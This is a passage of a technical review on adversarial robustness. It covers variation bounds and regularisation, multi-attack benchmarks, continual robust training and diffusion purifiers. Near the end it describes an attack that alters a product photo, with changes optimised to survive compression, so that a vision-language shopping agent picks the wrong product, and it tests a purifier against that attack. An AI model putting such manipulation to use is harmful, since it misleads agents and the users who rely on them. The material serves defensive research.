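Dai and colleagues ask when training against one threat model should protect against another. The source, $S$, is the threat model used in training, and the target, $T$, is the one the attacker uses. The target allows every change the source allows, and some others. For example, the source might allow changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value, and the target might also allow slight warping.

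Their main quantity is variation. For each image $x$, it takes the two allowed versions, $a$ and $b$, whose feature vectors lie furthest apart, and then averages this distance over all images:

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ \max_{a,\,b\,\in\,T(x)} \big\|h(a) - h(b)\big\|_2 \Big]$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average losses under the worst attacks from the source and the target. Dai and colleagues prove that

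$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

where σ is the most that the final layer $g$ can stretch a distance between feature vectors, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the class scores. The proof is short. Take the worst image that each attacker can make from the same original. Both images belong to the target threat model, so on average their features differ by at most the variation. The final layer can multiply that difference by at most σ, and the loss can multiply the result by at most ρ.

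The bound has an obvious practical problem, which is that nobody can measure variation on an attack that they don't know about. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which limits how much larger the variation can be on the target than on the source:

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

This has to hold for every feature extractor the network could learn, and the function must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, reducing variation on the known attack also lowers the upper bound on the loss under the unknown one.

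An expansion function doesn't always exist. If the source contains only the clean image, as it does for defences that cluster only clean features, the variation on the source is zero for every network, while the variation on the target could be anything.

For a linear feature extractor, an expansion function exists between $\ell_p$ threat models. Suppose that $h(x) = Wx$ and that the attacker has an $\ell_2$ limit of ε. The variation is 2ε times the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. Doubling the limit doubles the variation, so $s(v) = 2v$ is an expansion function from the limit ε to the limit 2ε.

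Going from one norm to another is harder. Dai and colleagues assume that the greatest stretch of $W$ is at most $B$ times its smallest. For a source with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and a target that adds $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, their formula gives $s(v) \approx 3.5Bv$, because the largest such change has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, about 3.5 times the source's limit. But $B$ is very large for any layer that shrinks some directions almost to zero, and a good classifier has to discard a lot of detail.

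For neural networks, Dai and colleagues have measurements instead of a proof. They computed the variation of 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks for each source. In every $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ combination they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. A straight line fitted poorly with spatial warping as the source, because the target variation rose much more steeply near zero source variation.

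### How loose is the bound?

Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under a new attack. They used the fitted lines to predict the highest possible loss for two networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, one of which also had a penalty on variation.

| Target attack | No penalty, predicted | No penalty, actual | With penalty, predicted | With penalty, actual |
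|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| Spatial warping | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.30. All six predictions are higher, so none of them rules out a classifier that performs no better than guessing.

The fitted lines aren't guaranteed upper bounds on the loss either. For a network trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and a penalty, the predicted maximum loss at a limit of 1 was 1.16, but the actual loss was 1.51. One possible reason is that a gradient search may not find the largest distance between feature vectors.

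The bound also concerns loss, which can change while accuracy stays the same. If a network halves all its class scores, its variation halves but its decisions don't change. In the table's networks, the penalty cut the source variation from 4.90 to 0.98, and part of that fall probably came from smaller scores. Robust accuracy is therefore a better test of the method than the gap between the losses.

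### Training with a variation penalty

Variation regularisation adds the source variation to adversarial training:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',\,x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2 \Big]$$

Computing the second term starts with two randomly altered versions of an image. PGD then changes both jointly to push their feature vectors as far apart as possible, and the network learns to bring those vectors back together. In the main experiments, $h$ includes every layer, so the penalty acts directly on the class scores.

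This method is a form of local compactness because it shrinks the region of feature space that an attacker can reach from one image. It uses no class centres or labels and never compares different images, so only the classification loss keeps the classes separate. Unlike the local penalty of Bui and colleagues, it searches for the largest movement of any kind in feature space.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against attacks including StAdv, which warps an image by slightly shifting its pixels, and ReColor, which shifts its colours. In each column after "Source", an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both the source attack and the attack named in that column. In the last column, the classifier must withstand all of the attacks.

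| Training | Clean | Source | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| With penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 66.52% | 0.33% |
| With penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 67.30% | 11.77% |

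The penalty helped most against warping, which neither network had seen in training. It also helped when the attack used in training was allowed to make larger changes. Recolouring made almost no difference, because the networks already misclassified nearly all of the same images under the source attack.

Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks did not improve accuracy on the $\ell_2$ target, and it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. A slightly larger share of the images the network classified correctly before an attack withstood the $\ell_2$ target (33% compared with 30%), but this only offset the loss of clean accuracy. The $\ell_2$-trained network gained about as much as the $\ell_\infty$-trained one on the union of all attacks and lost only three points of clean accuracy.

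The gains are consistent across training runs. Over three runs with $\ell_\infty$ training, average accuracy on the union rose from 2.16% to 13.35%, and the spread between runs was below one point. But a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack, so 12.59% is still very low.

The choice of training attack matters as much as the penalty. Perceptual adversarial training uses attacks limited by LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity, so its training examples cover many kinds of change at once. Dai and colleagues added their penalty to this method on a ResNet-50. With a small LPIPS limit, accuracy on a union of four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. With a limit twice as large, perceptual training already scored 27.8% on the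 union without the penalty and 28.8% with it. (This union used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

### A ranking across 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The score for each attack is the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. A classifier can therefore score well on a very strong attack despite low accuracy, if the ResNet-18's accuracy is also low.

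The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30, from a classifier that combined perceptual training with variation regularisation. Perceptual training alone came second with 3.04. On its worst attack, even the top classifier had about a thirtieth of the accuracy that training against that attack would give. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

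Methods that improve robustness to a single attack did not always help here. In experiments with perceptual training, adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Smaller networks generally scored better than larger ones, perhaps because larger ones overfit to the attacks used in training.

The ranking covers only deterministic classifiers with nonzero gradients and no optimisation at test time, because its attacks might give misleading results for other designs. This excludes diffusion purifiers and defences like Defense-GAN, so the benchmark can't show whether purification generalises better than training.

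### When new attacks arrive over time

A company that can't foresee every attack could also update its classifier when a new one appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The company first trains the classifier against one attack for 100 epochs and deploys it, then fine-tunes it for ten epochs after each new attack appears. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone can make the classifier forget how to resist the old ones.

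Their bound does not require one threat model to contain the other. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it limits the difference between the losses under attacks 1 and 2 by

$$|L_1 - L_2| \le M\, \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{x' \in C_1(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 \Big]$$

Here $h$ gives the class scores, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the changes each attack allows, and $M$ plays the role of ρ. A path between the two attacked images can go through the clean image, so the difference can't exceed the sum of their distances from the clean image. Reducing either distance lowers this limit.

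Their main regulariser, adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation, penalises the distance from the clean image's scores to the furthest scores among its altered versions. If that distance is $r$, the variation, which is the distance between the two versions whose scores are furthest apart, is between $r$ and $2r$. To save time, the trainer uses a single optimisation step to find the furthest version. Two other regularisers need less computation because they skip this search and measure how far uniform or Gaussian noise moves the scores.

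The main CIFAR-10 experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 and introduced four attacks in the order $\ell_2$, warping, $\ell_\infty$ and recolouring. The table shows three points in this sequence. In the last two rows, fine-tuning also repeated the earlier attacks, and it used an attack more often if the network resisted it poorly.

| Training so far | Clean | $\ell_2$ | Warping | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | All four |
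|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| With regularisation | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |
| $\ell_2$, then warping only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| With regularisation | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 21.14% |
| All four in turn, with repeats | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
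| With regularisation | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Regularisation reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on warping, accuracy under the original $\ell_2$ attack fell by 24 points without regularisation and by less than 8 with it. The largest gain came before any fine-tuning. A regularised network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks scored 31.27% on all four attacks, more than the unregularised network scored after training on all of them. The three rounds of regularised fine-tuning added less than four points.

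These figures are reliable for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the main experiment ran the full AutoAttack on both. The warping and recolouring attacks each took only 20 gradient steps, so the gain from 2.08% to 48.23% under warping needs confirmation with a stronger optimiser. The gain also depends on the strength of the penalty, since accuracy under warping was 17.44% in a separate comparison with half the penalty weight.

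Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image did slightly better on the union, with 37.44%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole regularised sequence. It also gave better results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so the main advantage of the regularised method is that it takes less time.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also took networks trained on one attack and tested them against twelve types, including artificial snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. After $\ell_\infty$ training, the share of images classified correctly under all twelve (the union accuracy) was 1.31% without regularisation, 5.08% with the variation penalty and 5.52% with adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation. Uniform noise gave the highest union accuracy, 8.36%, but cut accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack itself from 50.98% to 40.59%. All four union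 accuracies are below the 10% that a constant answer would get. During fine-tuning, random noise often lowered union accuracy, while adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation usually raised it, in one case by 8.66 points.

### Are purifiers independent of the attack?

Nie and colleagues argue that DiffPure can defend against unseen threats because its diffusion model learns only what natural images look like, without any knowledge of the attack or the classifier. A classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks learns to resist those in particular. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, 70.9% under an $\ell_2$ attack and 55.0% under warping, compared with 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% for an $\ell_\infty$-trained classifier. But the DiffPure figures relied on the inaccurate gradients that also inflated its main results.

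Li and colleagues repeated the comparison across norms, using exact gradients for the purifiers. They added an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels. All three defences in the table used the same architecture, a WideResNet-70-16. The adversarially trained classifier had also learned from about 50 million generated images.

| Defence | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
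|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

DiffPure did much worse than the trained classifier on the attack that classifier had seen, but much better on the other two. So part of the claim holds under a proper attack, because purification does protect more evenly across these three norms. A fairer comparison would include a classifier trained on all three. ADBM's purifier was trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and its gain over DiffPure was almost as large on the unseen $\ell_1$ attack as on the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

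The results differ for attacks that move pixels. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) also attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, on 512 CIFAR-10 images, and included a warping attack. Its $\ell_2$ limit was 0.5, half the limit Li and colleagues used.

| Defence | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
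| Perceptual adversarial training | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.1$ | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.125$ | 40.62% | 75.59% | 12.89% |

DiffPure's accuracy under warping was 12.89%, far below the 55.0% in the original tests, although those tests used a different classifier. Perceptual training, which uses a broad set of attacks, was three times as accurate. At this smaller $\ell_2$ limit, the $\ell_\infty$-trained classifier was only a few points behind DiffPure, so the size of DiffPure's advantage depends on the limit.

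Yuezhang and Wei found that a diffusion purifier mainly shrinks changes that point off the manifold, which is probably why warping is hard for DiffPure. A slightly warped cat is still close to a natural picture of a cat, so the purifier is unlikely to undo the change. Nie and colleagues themselves note that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which leaves DiffPure unable to handle colour-related corruptions.

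The best noise level also varies with the kind of change. In the original DiffPure experiments, it ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 and was highest for warping. In the table above, raising $t^*$ from 0.1 to 0.125 helped against $\ell_2$ changes but hurt against $\ell_\infty$ changes. So even if a purifier is never trained on attacks, its designers still use them to tune it.

Newer purifiers are often trained on attacks. *DBLP* (2025) trains its purifier on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so it counts only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks as unseen. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a model that fills in hidden patches of an image. They found that attacks disturb which patches the model uses to reconstruct the others, and their purifier changes the input to reduce this disturbance. To make it more robust, they then fine-tune the model with a classification loss, which means the purifier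 no longer works independently of the classifier.

A purifier also depends on its training data. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that clean and robust accuracy both drop sharply when a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 purifies images from CIFAR-100. In the same tests, purifiers generalised better than adversarial training across norms, but worse across attack algorithms within the same norm.

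### Using the generative model as the classifier

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* goes further and removes the separate classifier. Its diffusion model can take a class as an extra input. To label an image, the method adds noise and measures how well the model predicts that noise for each possible class:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[ w_t \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\|_2^2 \big]\Big)$$

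Here $x_t$ is the image with noise ε added up to time $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise, and $w_t$ is a weight. If the model predicts the noise in the mottled 3 best when given the class "3", it classifies the image as a 3. The full method first changes each colour value by at most 8/255 to make the noise easier to predict without a class.

The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.67% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 82.03% under $\ell_2$ attacks and 89.45% under warping. The warping figure is hard to trust because it is barely below the 89.85% accuracy without any attack. Without the initial adjustment, accuracy under warping was 93.55%, exactly the same as with no attack, although the $\ell_\infty$ attack cut it to 35.94%. The warping attack apparently had no effect, which could mean that the classifier is very robust to warping or that the optimiser failed. In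 the paper's own checks, attacks using approximate gradients were as strong as those using exact ones, but a gradient-free warping attack would better distinguish these explanations.

*CLIPure* (2025) purifies the feature vector of a CLIP model instead of the pixels, so it works in feature space, as cluster defences do. It reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 88.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and 91.3% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, with 95.2% clean accuracy. A version that purified the latent codes of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, scored only 6.9% and 8.6%, and only 37.9% even on clean images.

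*CLIPure* used the same gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack for both norms, and a fault in the gradient would inflate both scores, so the two high scores are not independent evidence. The $\ell_\infty$ score is also almost 13 points above the best model on RobustBench, so it should be checked with a gradient-free attack and an attack designed for this purifier.

### How much the attacker knows

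Purifiers look best against attackers who don't know about them. On SVHN, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the defended system and one that transfers from an undefended classifier. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy under the four attacks, compared with 93.93% on clean images, while the best adversarially trained classifier averaged 81.38% under attack. But against a white-box attacker on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scores far below adversarial training at the same $\ell_\infty$ limit.

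*FlowPure* (2025) found the same contrast with a purifier based on normalizing flows, a type of generative model that transforms one distribution into another. Its deterministic versions resisted PGD and CW attacks well when the attacker did not know about the purifier. Under fully adaptive white-box attacks, all the purifiers in the study showed what the paper calls a "consistent collapse".

In some applications, an attacker may not know about the purifier. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested one such case, in which an AI agent looks at a web shop and picks one of five products. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a public model that handles images and text. The attacker knew this model and altered the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The changes could reach 64/255 per colour value, eight times the usual limit, and the attacker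 optimised them to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur.

A diffusion purifier kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0% on 60 attacked pages. Simple image transformations that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, such as mild JPEG compression, reached at most 40.0%. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. The purifier's advantage also held on a second model and on new pages. This is evidence that purification can carry over to much larger changes when the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

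The purifier also needed adapting to this task. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed, low resolution, and shrinking each image to that size made small text unreadable. In a separate test with questions about text in photographs, this lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the drop to 4.0 points.

Lin and colleagues also show how much partial knowledge of a defence can help an attacker. They defended the text-reading task with JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20, against changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 70.6% when the attacker had prepared only for settings between 60 and 95. It fell to 58.5% after the researchers added an attack prepared for settings from 10 to 95, even though the attacker still didn't know the exact setting.
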